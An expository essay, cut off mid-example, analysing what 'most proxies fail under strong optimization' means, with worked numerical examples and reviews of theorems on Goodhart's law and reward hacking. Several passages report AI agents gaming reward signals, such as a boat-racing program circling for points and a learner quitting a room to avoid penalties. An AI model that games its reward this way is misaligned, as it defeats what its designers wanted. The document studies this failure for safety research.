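# What "Most Proxies Fail Under Strong Optimization" Claims: Proxies, Typical Outcomes and Extreme Outcomes

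## Proxies, strong optimization and the four variants of Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that people measure or maximize in place of the thing they care about, usually because that thing is hard to observe. For example, teachers cannot observe learning directly, so they use exam scores as a proxy. Scores are ordinarily decent evidence of learning, because students who understand more tend to score higher. But if a school tries to improve its results by drilling past papers or steering weaker students away from hard subjects, scores can rise much faster than understanding.

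Arguments about the risks of AI rely on the same pattern. Designers cannot write down everything they want from an AI system, so they give it something simpler to pursue, and a capable system may pursue it much harder than any school pursues marks. People often shorten this worry to "most proxies fail under strong optimization". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies AI risk), makes a more guarded claim: a target can correlate highly with what people want, and optimizing it may still not bring them closer to what they want, "especially at high levels of optimization". This claim does not include the word "most", which gives the shorter sentence much of its force.

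### Outcomes, objectives and proxies

An outcome is any option that an optimizer can select, such as a lesson plan, a finished essay, a state of the world, or a policy, meaning a rule for how to act in every situation. The optimizer can be a person, a search program or a training process. The true objective, V, is a function that scores how good each outcome really is. The proxy, U, is the function that the optimizer maximizes instead of V. Every outcome has both a U score and a V score, and the two scores can differ.

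Suppose a student is preparing for an exam, and let U be her score and V the amount she learns. She can reread her notes (U = 60, V = 50), work through past papers (U = 75, V = 60) or buy the leaked questions (U = 98, V = 0). If she considers only the notes and the papers, maximizing U leads her to the papers, and she learns more than she would from her notes. If she also considers the leaked questions, maximizing U leads her to buy them, and she learns nothing. U and V are the same functions in both cases, and only the range of options she considers has changed.

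The letters vary between texts. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) also uses V for the true goal, while *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses G for the goal and M for the metric. Demski and Garrabrant swap the letters, using V for the proxy and U for the function people really want.

### How strong is strong optimization?

Optimization strength is how far selection pushes toward high U. Measuring it requires a starting distribution, which is the mix of outcomes that would occur without selection for U.

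The simplest measure of optimization strength is the number of options searched. Suppose we draw n outcomes at random from the starting distribution and keep the one with the highest U. With n = 1 there is no optimization, and selection gets stronger as n grows. Garrabrant uses this picture of optimization pressure in one of his examples. If the marks from random study plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 plans scores about 65 on average, the best of 1,000 about 82, and the best of a million about 99. Returns diminish quickly, at least on a bell curve. These scores are values of U only, and V may change quite differently as n grows.

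A second measure of optimization strength is the fraction of outcomes kept. The optimizer ranks the outcomes by U, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one of those at random. A smaller f means stronger optimization. Manheim and Garrabrant use nearly the same setup, in which a regulator permits only states whose metric reaches a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold leaves a smaller fraction. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a procedure called a quantilizer, which draws from the top fraction, as a way to optimize somewhat without optimizing too hard.

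The top fraction also gives a bound on how misleading U can be. Suppose U differs from V by at most c on average across the starting distribution. In the worst case, all of that error falls inside the fraction f that the quantilizer keeps, so the average error there is at most c/f. If marks differ from learning by half a point on average, they differ by at most 5 points on average among the top 10% of plans, and by at most 50 among the top 1%. The real error may be far below this bound, but the bound grows as f shrinks, and it depends on an accurate estimate of c.

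Some optimizers do not pick from a list. A training process, for instance, gradually changes what a program tends to produce, and then there is no n to count. Distance from the starting distribution works here. Call the starting distribution P and the distribution after optimization Q. A common choice of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)),

which is the average, over outcomes drawn from Q, of how many times P's probability would have to double to reach Q's. Its unit is the bit. Picking at random from the top half of outcomes makes each of them twice as likely as before, which is a distance of one bit. The top quarter is two bits away, and in general the top fraction f is log₂(1/f) bits away, so the top 1% is about 6.6 bits. Taking the best of 100 draws comes to about 5.2 bits. The measures roughly agree on simple cases, then, though distance has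 a quirk of its own: a distribution can move a long way without moving toward high U, so the figure means little unless U has also gone up.

All three measures depend on the starting point. The best of a thousand plans written by experienced teachers is very different from the best of a thousand random plans, even though n is the same. "Strong" optimization therefore has a fixed meaning only relative to a stated starting point.

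### Goodhart's remark and its popular version

The idea that proxies fail under pressure is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. He tells the story in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a short entry on a central-banking blog. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for some measure of the money in the economy in order to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was particularly bad for the measure the central bank had picked.

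At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that this fitted "Goodhart's Law", by which "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In hindsight, he explains that people change their behaviour to meet the target, and that the authorities have reason to overlook this because they want to claim success. The line caught on, and Goodhart (2006) himself used the same wording three decades later, when he asked whether the law could help explain inflation under Europe's monetary union.

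Most people know the law in a different wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about audit in British universities. Strathern took the law from Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), where it reads "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's version has "a measure" where Hoskin's has "every measure".

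Neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's contains the word "most", and neither specifies what one would have to count to test it. Goodhart's "any" sounds universal, but "tend to" weakens it. His sentence could mean that most regularities collapse, or that each regularity collapses on most of the occasions when someone puts pressure on it. The evidence behind it did involve a count of countries and their chosen monetary measures in the years up to 1975, but the law itself includes no count. Strathern's "a measure" is looser still, because it is the kind of generalization people make without counting, as in "a dog has four legs".

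Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences differ from "most proxies fail under strong optimization" in two other ways. Goodhart's "pressure" and Strathern's "target" don't specify an amount, so neither sentence distinguishes mild optimization from strong. Both sentences are about the link between the measure and the goal, which can weaken even as results on the goal improve. If a school's push for marks raises scores by 20 points and learning by 2, the marks have become a worse measure, but the students have still learned more. Whether that counts as failure depends on what one compares it with. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the problem as further optimization becoming "ineffective or harmful", which covers very different outcomes, from drilling that wastes time to drilling that leaves students worse off.

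### Garrabrant's four variants

In 2017, Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail when people optimize for it, and he illustrated each with an example about height and basketball.

- Regressional: whoever selects for high U also selects for the difference between U and V. Height helps in basketball, but the best player, by Garrabrant's reckoning, is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.
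- Causal: when U and V go together but U does not bring V about, pushing U up directly may leave V where it was. Someone who wants to be taller notices that skilled players tend to be tall, and takes up basketball practice.
- Extremal: situations in which U is extremely high may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people saw U and V go together. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
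- Adversarial: optimizing for U gives agents with other goals a reason to tie those goals to high U, which destroys the tie between U and V. Aspiring NBA players might lie about their height.

Which variant a case belongs to depends partly on who is optimizing. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' marks. If the teacher is using marks to try to improve learning, this is causal Goodhart, because raising the marks doesn't make students learn more. If someone else is using the marks to judge the teacher, the same act is adversarial Goodhart.

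Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, as optimization gets stronger, regressional effects tend to appear first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones, roughly in that order. They warn against assuming that solving some of the four variants solves Goodhart's law as a whole. They propose the order informally, without proof, and exceptions would be easy to construct. For example, job applicants lie about themselves even to employers who are hardly optimizing.

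### What "most" counts

"Most", like "all" and "some", is a quantifier, a word for how many things of some kind have a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* describes such words as expressing relations between two sets. "All students passed" is true when the set of students lies inside the set of people who passed, and "some students passed" is true when the two sets overlap. For a finite number of students, "most students passed" is true when more than half of them passed.

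The two sets play different roles. The philosopher Dag Westerståhl, in *Explaining Quantifier Restriction*, uses the sentence "Most students came to the party", whose truth depends only on the students, not on how many non-students were there. If sixty out of a hundred students came, the sentence is true even if two hundred other people came too, though "Most people at the party were students" would then be false.

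Whether a claim about "most" is true can depend on what is being counted. Suppose a college has eight seminars with 10 students each and two lectures with 100 each, and every student takes exactly one course. Most of the courses are small, but only 80 of the 280 students are in a small course. The phrase "classes here are mostly small" could refer to courses or to students, so a prospectus that truthfully says most courses are small could still mislead applicants. "Most proxies fail under strong optimization" is ambiguous in the same way, since "most" could refer to the proxies someone could have chosen, the outcomes that score well on one particular proxy, or only the outcomes at the very top of that proxy's scale.

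## Three claims that "most proxies fail" can express

Each of these readings becomes a separate claim once we specify what "most" counts. V stays fixed throughout, an outcome x is bad if V(x) is below a threshold b, and top(U) is the outcome with the highest U score.

### The claims in logical form

Suppose "most" counts proxies. The claim about proxies then concerns a class of them, C, and the outcome at the top of each one's ranking:

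Most U in C: V(top(U)) < b.

The claim depends only on each proxy's top-scoring option, so it can be true whether or not the option a proxy ranks tenth is any good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a paper about programs that learn from a reward signal with errors in it, uses this reading when it paraphrases Goodhart's law as "most measures of success cease to be good measures when used as targets". Testing the claim requires specifying which proxies belong to C and how much weight each gets.

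When two or more outcomes share the top score, the formula needs a rule for ties. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict one in its model of an agent that optimizes the world for an imperfect copy of human values. A proxy counts as catastrophic there only if every outcome with the top score is bad.

Now suppose somebody has already chosen a proxy, and "most" counts outcomes. The claim about high-scoring outcomes involves a threshold t:

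Most x with U(x) ≥ t: V(x) < b.

This formula is incomplete until someone fills in t. It can be false for the top tenth of outcomes and true for the top thousandth. The claim about extreme outcomes is that a switch of this kind happens somewhere on the scale:

There is a score t* such that most x with U(x) ≥ t* have V(x) < b, while most x with s ≤ U(x) < t* have V(x) ≥ b.

Here s is some lower score, and weak search finds outcomes between s and t*. "Most" still appears, but "there is" matters more, because the claim is mainly that beyond some point, a higher score stops indicating a better outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant give a minimal model, in which V differs from U by one amount up to a certain score and by another amount beyond it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that someone who optimizes weakly may see no sign of trouble. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which argues for limiting how hard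 general-purpose AI systems optimize, goes further, claiming that nobody can locate the breakpoint in advance.

Arguments about AI often combine "most proxies" with "at the extreme". Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme" leads to human extinction, and they take no position on whether it is true. They call this the weak version because it requires extinction only in the limit of unlimited optimization. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimization leads to extinction and how that amount depends on the goal.

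The two versions differ in the order of their quantifiers. "For most proxies there is a level of optimization at which they fail" allows a different level for each proxy. "There is a level of optimization at which most proxies fail" requires one level that covers most of them. Suppose there are ten proxies, and the first fails after a search through 10 options, the next after 100, and so on up to 10 billion. All ten eventually fail, but only three fail in a search through 1,000 options. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular AI system is dangerous needs the second kind of statement, made about that system's level of optimization.

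### A million options

We can check the claims by arithmetic in an example. An optimizer can pick any of 1,000,000 options, whose true values V are evenly spaced from 0 to 0.9, with an average of 0.45. The proxy U equals V except at K randomly chosen options, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of V. With K = 100, the proxy is correct for 99.99% of the options.

A correct option never scores above 0.9, but an error does so one time in ten. If even one error scores above 0.9, the top-scoring option is an error. All K errors stay below 0.9 with probability 0.9^K, so

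P(the top-scoring option is an error) = 1 − 0.9^K.

This probability is 10% for K = 1, 65% for K = 10 and 99.997% for K = 100. It first exceeds 50% at K = 7, or seven errors in a million options.

Errors become rare further down the ranking. With K = 100, about ten errors score above 0.9, and they top the list whether one keeps a hundred options or ten thousand. Keeping more options adds almost only correct ones. The top 10,000 scores reach down to about 0.891, which lets in roughly one more error, so about 11 of the 10,000 are errors.

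| Options kept (K = 100) | Share of errors | Average V of a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | about 0.1% | 0.895 |
| Top 1,000 | about 1% | 0.895 |
| Top 100 | about 10% | 0.855 |
| Top 10 | about 88% | 0.50 |
| Top 1 | 99.997% | 0.45 |

The figure for the top 10 is below 100% because the number of errors above 0.9 varies, usually between 4 and 16. When there are fewer than ten, correct options fill the remaining places. The last column follows from the share of errors. A correct option near the top is worth almost 0.9, while an error falls on a random option, so it is worth 0.45 on average.

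Let the bar b be 0.8, and let C be all the proxies that this recipe can produce with K = 100, each weighted by its probability. The claim about proxies is true, because the top-scoring option is bad for about 89% of them (eight errors in nine are worth less than 0.8). For a typical proxy from C, only about 10 of the 10,000 options in the top 1% are bad, so the claim about high-scoring outcomes is false at that threshold. The claim about extreme outcomes is true with t* at 0.9, because every option scoring above 0.9 is an error, while between 0.8 and 0.9 there are about 111,000 correct options and ten or so errors. Whether "most proxies fail under strong optimization" is true of this example therefore depends on which of the three claims is meant.

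As the optimizer searches more options, the average value of the highest scorer rises and then falls. It is 0.82 for 10 random draws and 0.89 for 100, and it peaks at 0.896 at around 450. It then drops to 0.86 for 10,000 draws, 0.61 for 100,000, and 0.45 for the full million, which is no better than a single random draw. A careful tester would probably miss the problem, because comparing U with V at 1,000 random options reveals no error about nine times in ten.

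Much of this depends on errors being the only options that can score in the top tenth of the scale. If their random scores ran from 0 to 0.9, like the true values, the top-scoring option would be an error only about once in 10,000. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points, and lost every race. They remark that in such examples the wrong rewards coincide exactly with the states the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if errors fell at random. The million options are an exception, since their errors do fall at random and the optimizer still finds one, because a few errors score higher than any correct option can.

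The claim about high-scoring outcomes is much harder to make true. Even if an adversary placed the 100 errors, choosing options worth 0 and giving each a score of 1, the errors would make up only 1% of the top 10,000. Everitt and colleagues prove a more general result. They assume that high rewards are plentiful, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that at most 0.1% of states have a wrong reward. An agent that picks at random among the states scoring above about 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1, then loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with the best possible agent, wherever the errors lie. Under similar assumptions, an agent that maximizes the reward signal can lose almost everything.

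With randomly placed errors, K has to reach about 48,000, or nearly 5% of all options, before errors make up half of the top 1%. By comparison, seven errors were enough to spoil the maximum.

### Good classes with a bad member

The example shows that the claim about proxies can be true while the claim about high-scoring outcomes is false. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a thousand teams each write a proxy for the same million options. 999 of the proxies equal V exactly, and one has a sign error that makes it 0.9 − V. The claim about proxies is false, because 999 of them put the best option on top. For the reversed proxy, however, most high-scoring outcomes are bad at any threshold. Its top 10,000 options all have V below 0.01.

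The claim about extreme outcomes is also false for the reversed proxy. The claim requires weak search to find mostly good options, but the good options here all score 0.1 or less, so a search for high scores almost never finds them. The highest-scoring of ten random draws is worth about 0.08 on average, less than a single random draw. Users would notice this quickly, so in practice a proxy that misleads even a weak search may be less dangerous than one that goes wrong only at the highest scores, although the first looks much worse in a count of outcomes.

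When the outcomes are policies, a single local error can have a similar effect to the cruder mistake of reversing a sign. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice among many actions. One action leads to a state that is worth nearly 1 and has a correct reward. All the others lead to a single faulty state that is worth 0 but has a reward signal of 1, so with 1,000 actions, 999 lead to the faulty state. The same thing can happen with longer plans. If there are many ways to reach and leave a faulty state, a wide range of policies score highly because they pass through it, and choosing at random among the highest-scoring policies only selects a route to the same error. Bad high scorers are therefore rare among states but a majority among policies.

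Strong search sometimes does better than weak search. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, describes a program learning to cross a room. Stepping out of bounds ended the episode without penalty. The program kept running into negative rewards, and the positive reward was too hard to get, so it learned to leave the room at once and take zero. Reaching the goal would have earned the highest score and would also have been what the programmer wanted. The proxy's best outcome was fine, and the problem was with the mediocre outcomes that a limited learner could reach. The claim about proxies does not count such a proxy as a failure, even though it disappointed everyone who used it.

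If, for most proxies in C, every outcome above some score is bad and at least one outcome lies above that score, then most proxies in C have a bad top outcome. So the claim about extreme outcomes, in this strict form and for most members of a class, implies the claim about proxies for that class. The converse fails, because a proxy with a bad top outcome may be like the reversed proxy.

### Counting outcomes and averaging them

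Mathematical work on Goodhart's law often uses an average where these formulas use "most". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines E[V | U > u], the average V of all outcomes that score above u, as u rises toward the highest possible score. There is "no Goodhart" if this average rises to the highest value V can take and U stays informative. The formal definition of strong Goodhart is that the average falls to the lowest value V can take.

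The million options fit neither description. The average starts at 0.45 when u is 0, climbs to almost 0.9, and drops back to 0.45 once u passes 0.9. That is half the best value, but still well above zero. Among the options that score above 0.9, U and V are unrelated, which is closer to what the paper calls weak Goodhart.

Counting and averaging can also give opposite answers. Suppose that each of the 100 errors is a disaster worth −1,000. Errors still make up only 0.1% of the top 10,000, so most high-scoring outcomes are as good as before. But a random pick from the top 10,000 is now worth about −0.2 on average, because the errors contribute −1 to the average, which outweighs the value of the rest. "Most high-scoring outcomes are fine" can therefore be true without reassuring somebody worried about rare disasters, who also needs to know how bad the bad outcomes are.

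### Four standards of failure

So far, the bar b has been set at 0.8 for convenience. Writers on proxies use at least four different standards for it, and whether most proxies fail depends on which one is used. The table applies each standard to the top-scoring option of the K = 100 proxies.

| V compared with | Failure means | Share of proxies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome's own score | V is more than 0.1 below U | 99% |
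| The best available outcome | V is more than 0.1 below 0.9 | 89% |
| The baseline, here 0.45 | V is below 0.45 | just under 50% |
| The worst possible outcome | V is less than 0.1 above 0 | 11% |

Comparing an outcome with its own score measures disappointment. The top option scores about 0.99 on average but is worth 0.45. This is the right comparison for someone who uses the score as a forecast, for instance to decide how much to pay for an option. It is little help in judging whether the choice was a mistake, since even the best choice can fall short of its score.

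Everitt and colleagues compare an agent's outcome with the best available one. They measure regret, the difference between what the agent achieves and what an agent with full knowledge would achieve. Any imperfect proxy will miss the best option sooner or later, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is too obvious to deserve the name of Goodhart's law. Under its preferred definition, a proxy fails only when the result is worse than one would expect from an imperfect correlation. The comparison is then with the best result one could hope for given U, rather than with the best option.

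Comparing against a baseline shows whether optimization did any good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They measure their results against the value obtained with no optimization.

Cross and colleagues define a full catastrophe as a proxy that drives V down to the lowest value in the model. They illustrate it with two trains at a junction. The human values are 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The proxy agrees with these values except that it gives the crash a score of 1, so its top outcome is the worst one. If the proxy had overrated the outcome worth 0.4 instead, optimizing it would have lost more than half of the attainable value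 without being a full catastrophe. (They also define partial catastrophes, in which V ends up at or below some chosen level.) Among the million options, the top scorer is the worst option for about one in a million of the K = 100 proxies.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that neither the best nor the worst outcome is a good reference point for measuring the risk from misaligned AI. An agent that falls short of the best outcome may still do a great deal of good, so a theorem about regret cannot distinguish helpful agents from harmful ones. The worst outcome is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that pursues some other goal and causes harm as a side effect. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals, but a much smaller one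 than if people had set out to torture them.

They therefore define two reference values between the extremes. The baseline value, V∅, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent, including the improvements people would go on making without it. Performance below V∅ is detrimental, but that includes harm as minor as a robot knocking over a vase, so the definition also needs a measure of degree.

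That measure comes from orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the expected value of a course of events that carries no information about what people want. To make this precise, Marklund and colleagues take the simplest probability distribution over courses of events, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

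This includes all performance at or below the baseline when η = 0, but only performance at or below that of an arbitrary world when η = 1.

The worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares, with one square to seek and one to avoid, both in random places. People have already moved near the good square, and without an agent they keep drifting toward it. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting point and 3.7 from later progress. Orthogonal value is 0, because a path that ignores where the two squares are gains as much from the good one as it loses from the bad one. An agent that achieves 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, even though its score is positive.

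A bad path through a grid is not a catastrophe, so the paper also uses an example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things from blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. Very short programs can describe a world in which every block is random, or one that is nothing but air. A program that short almost certainly cannot describe a city the player would like, or one the player would hate, such as a city where every building looks like a giant spider. Orthogonal value is then far below the baseline and far above the worst case. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though the paper treats such languages as pathological.

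The definition is a scale and includes no prediction about where AI systems will end up on it. Marklund and colleagues first tried to define the lower reference value as what a very capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They dropped that version because it relied on an assumption about what such an agent would do, which is what an argument for AI risk has to establish.

In the million-option example, the proxy's top option is worth 0.45 on average, the same as a random pick. Compared with a random pick, maximizing the proxy therefore neither gains nor loses anything on average. Suppose instead that people already have an option worth 0.6 and would keep it if nobody ran the optimizer. Maximizing the proxy then loses 0.15 on average, and about two thirds of the K = 100 proxies leave people worse off. If an option's label gives no hint of its value, a choice unrelated to V is worth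 0.45, so the loss is the entire drop from baseline to orthogonal value, and the performance is 1-catastrophic on the scale of Marklund and colleagues. If people start with an option worth only 0.2, the same 0.45 is an improvement, and the formula for that scale doesn't apply, because it makes sense only when the baseline is above the orthogonal value.

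## What the theorems prove about all proxies and about some proxy

In the million-option example, a recipe gave every proxy a probability, so we could calculate what share of proxies failed. The best-known theorems on proxies don't assign such probabilities. They prove something about every proxy in a class, or that the class contains at least one proxy of a certain kind. A theorem about every proxy also covers most of them, so it would prove the claim about proxies if it showed that the top-scoring outcome is bad, but the theorem that covers the most proxies has a much weaker conclusion.

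### Every imperfect proxy misranks some pair of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study agents that act in an environment step by step. A reward function gives points for each action in each state, and a policy's score is the expected total of these points, with later points usually counting for less. Two reward functions, with scores V and U, form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises one score and lowers the other.

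Some pairs are unhackable for dull reasons. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same score, since there is then no comparison to get wrong. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Theorem 1 in the paper is that there are no other exceptions, provided that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning at least one policy together with all the policies that differ from it slightly in their probabilities. The set of all policies meets this condition, because a policy may choose its actions at random. In logical form, for any V that is not trivial:

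For every U that is neither trivial nor equivalent to V, some policy scores higher than another on U but lower on V.

The theorem covers every imperfect proxy, but it proves only that U ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The claim that most proxies fail under strong optimization requires V(top(U)) to be low, and top(U) doesn't appear in the theorem's formula.

Misranking is hard to avoid because, once an agent can randomize, a proxy has to match the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among A, B and C, which are worth 10, 4 and 0 by V and 10, 6 and 0 by U. U ranks the three options correctly. But the agent can also toss a fair coin between A and C, which has an expected value of 5 on both functions. The coin toss is therefore better than B by V and worse than B by U.

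The general proof is geometric. Skalse and colleagues describe each policy by its visit counts, which record how often it can expect to take each action in each state (again with less weight on later visits). A policy's score is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards. So policies are points in a space, a reward function picks out a direction in that space, and policies with equal scores lie on a flat surface at right angles to that direction. Take one policy and draw the surface for V and the surface for U through it. If the surfaces differ, there is a wedge of points on the good side of one and the bad side of the other. An open set of policies surrounds the point completely, so some of those policies lie in the wedge. The wedge disappears only when U and V point the same way, which makes them equivalent. (If they point in opposite ways, every comparison is wrong.)

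The wedge can be very thin. If the directions of U and V are 1 degree apart, a small change of policy in a random direction lands in the wedge one time in 180. If they are 90 degrees apart, it lands there half the time. Theorem 1 puts both proxies in the same category.

The same picture explains why hackability is generic. In an environment with ten states and five actions in each, reward functions fill a space of 40 dimensions once we ignore differences that never affect a ranking. The proxies equivalent to V form a single ray in that space, and the trivial ones a single point. Every other proxy is hackable, and even a tiny error in a reward is usually enough to leave the ray. A designer who copied V exactly would be on the ray every time, so hackability isn't likely in every sense. We also can't tell from this how much damage the hacking would do.

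The outcome that scores highest on a hackable proxy can also be the best by V. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that chooses which rooms to clean. The attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, while the proxy gives one point for each room. The proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher on it than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). But a robot that maximizes the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also best by V. The misranking only matters if something rules that policy out, such as a battery that lasts long enough for the two small rooms or the kitchen, but not all three.

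Suppose U and V differ by at most c for every policy. Then top(U) is worth at least its U score minus c. Its U score is at least that of the truly best policy, which is at least that policy's V score minus c. So maximizing U loses at most 2c. If V has a single best policy, the loss is zero for every proxy close enough to V, because the visit counts form a shape with flat sides and corners, and tilting the direction slightly leaves the same corner highest. Nearly all of these proxies are hackable, as a generic proxy is, but they fill a substantial region of the space and maximizing any of them does no harm.

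Theorem 1 still applies if we consider only policies that score well, because the policies whose U score is within any ε > 0 of the highest contain an open set. So U misranks some pair even among these policies. The two policies differ by at most ε in U, but the theorem doesn't determine how much they differ in V.

Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict definition because they did not want to assume anything about the route that training takes. Training may never reach the best policy for U, and it may pass through many others on the way. If a pair is unhackable, no step that raises U can lower V, whatever the route. A pair can lack this strong guarantee without anything going wrong, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also point out that their definition counts a harmless kind of disagreement, in which a complicated policy has a low U and a high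 V. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not stumble on a solution to climate change, so it matters little that its reward function undervalues one.

Their discussion goes further and concludes that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Calling them almost certainly hackable is a fair summary of genericity if the learning process never produces a reward function exactly on the ray. The conclusion that they cannot be safely optimized needs a further premise about how often training finds the misranked policies and how much worse those policies are.

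*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where the reward function is correct but the agent has a wrong model of how its actions change the world. The proxy U is the score a policy would get if the model were right. The proof needs new methods because a policy's score is linear in the reward function but not in the model. The conclusion is still that, on any policy set that contains an open set, every imperfect model misranks some pair of policies, unless it is trivial or ranks all policies correctly.

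The paper then accounts for severity by counting a misranking only if one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and, for any action, the model misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability over what happens next. If about 10 steps matter, no misranking exceeds about 0.09 points out of a possible 10. If about 100 steps matter, the limit is about 9 points out of a possible 100. Both models are "exploitable" in the strict sense, but the possible misrankings are far smaller in the first.

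### Policies that never randomize

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies (which never choose at random) in an environment with finitely many states and actions. In the example with A, B and C, if we remove the coin toss, the proxy that scores them 10, 6 and 0 ranks everything correctly. More generally, if V has no ties on a finite set, every proxy close enough to V has the same ranking. The unhackable proxies then include a whole region around V, so hackability is no longer generic.

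Skalse and colleagues also prove, in their Theorem 2, that a finite set of policies allows unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to V. As they stated it, the theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. This is not quite enough. With exactly two policies, U can agree with V, reverse V, or tie the two, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, and there is no fourth possibility. The corrected version in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* requires that the visit counts do not all lie on one line:

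For every finite set of policies whose visit counts are not collinear, and for every V, there is a non-trivial U that is unhackable with respect to V but not equivalent to V.

The proof gradually turns V into its opposite, −V. Along the way, some pair of policies must swap places, and they must tie before they swap. If we stop at the first tie, no comparison has reversed yet, so the proxy there is unhackable. If all the visit counts lie on one line, every pair ties at the same moment and the proxy is trivial, but otherwise there is a route that avoids this. The correction excludes only degenerate cases and doesn't change the main conclusions of Skalse and colleagues.

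An unhackable proxy of this type is not necessarily a good one to maximize. Suppose U gives A and B 5 points each and C none. U reverses no comparison, so the pair is unhackable on the three options. But an optimizer that maximizes U may pick B, even though B is worth 4 and A is worth 10. A proxy can therefore have a bad top outcome without being hackable, and vice versa.

### Proxies that leave something out

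Another theorem has a more alarming conclusion but covers a smaller class of proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a state of the world by a list of attributes, such as the amount of happiness or beauty in it. V increases with every attribute. The proxy U increases with every attribute it includes but leaves out at least one. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

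The first result is that if optimization of U settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could cut it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that U includes, and raise U, so the state would not be the best one for U.

One of their examples is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. V is their sum, and the resource limit is that their squares add up to at most 100. Suppose that U includes only revenue and engagement and that no attribute can go below zero. The optimizer ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, so V is about 14.1. The highest possible V is 20, with 5 of each attribute. Optimizing U lowers V if the system began with 4 of each (V = 16),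 but raises it if the system began with 3 of each (V = 12).

Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always a mistake either. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical paper on this model, gives a case with two attributes, where x + y can be at most 5, V = x + 2y and U = y. The proxy U ignores x, so the optimizer reduces x to its minimum. If that minimum is zero, the optimizer ends at y = 5 and V = 10, the highest V available.

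Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore need a further condition to show that V suffers. It is that for any level u, the affordable states with V of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, if one moves far enough in any direction, the world becomes either unaffordable or worse than u. Under this condition they prove a strong result:

If U omits an attribute k, then for every level u there is a bound B such that maximizing U eventually brings V down to u or lower whenever k's lowest possible value is below B.

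The quantifiers at the start of the formula cover all proxies in the class and any u, however low. The bound B comes after u, so a lower u may need a lower B. In a particular world, where the lowest possible values are already fixed, V may never get down to u. The formula therefore doesn't imply that maximizing an incomplete proxy in that world makes V fall without limit.

Neth has an example that makes this plain. There are two attributes, x and y, neither of which can go below 0, and the affordable states are those with

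2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

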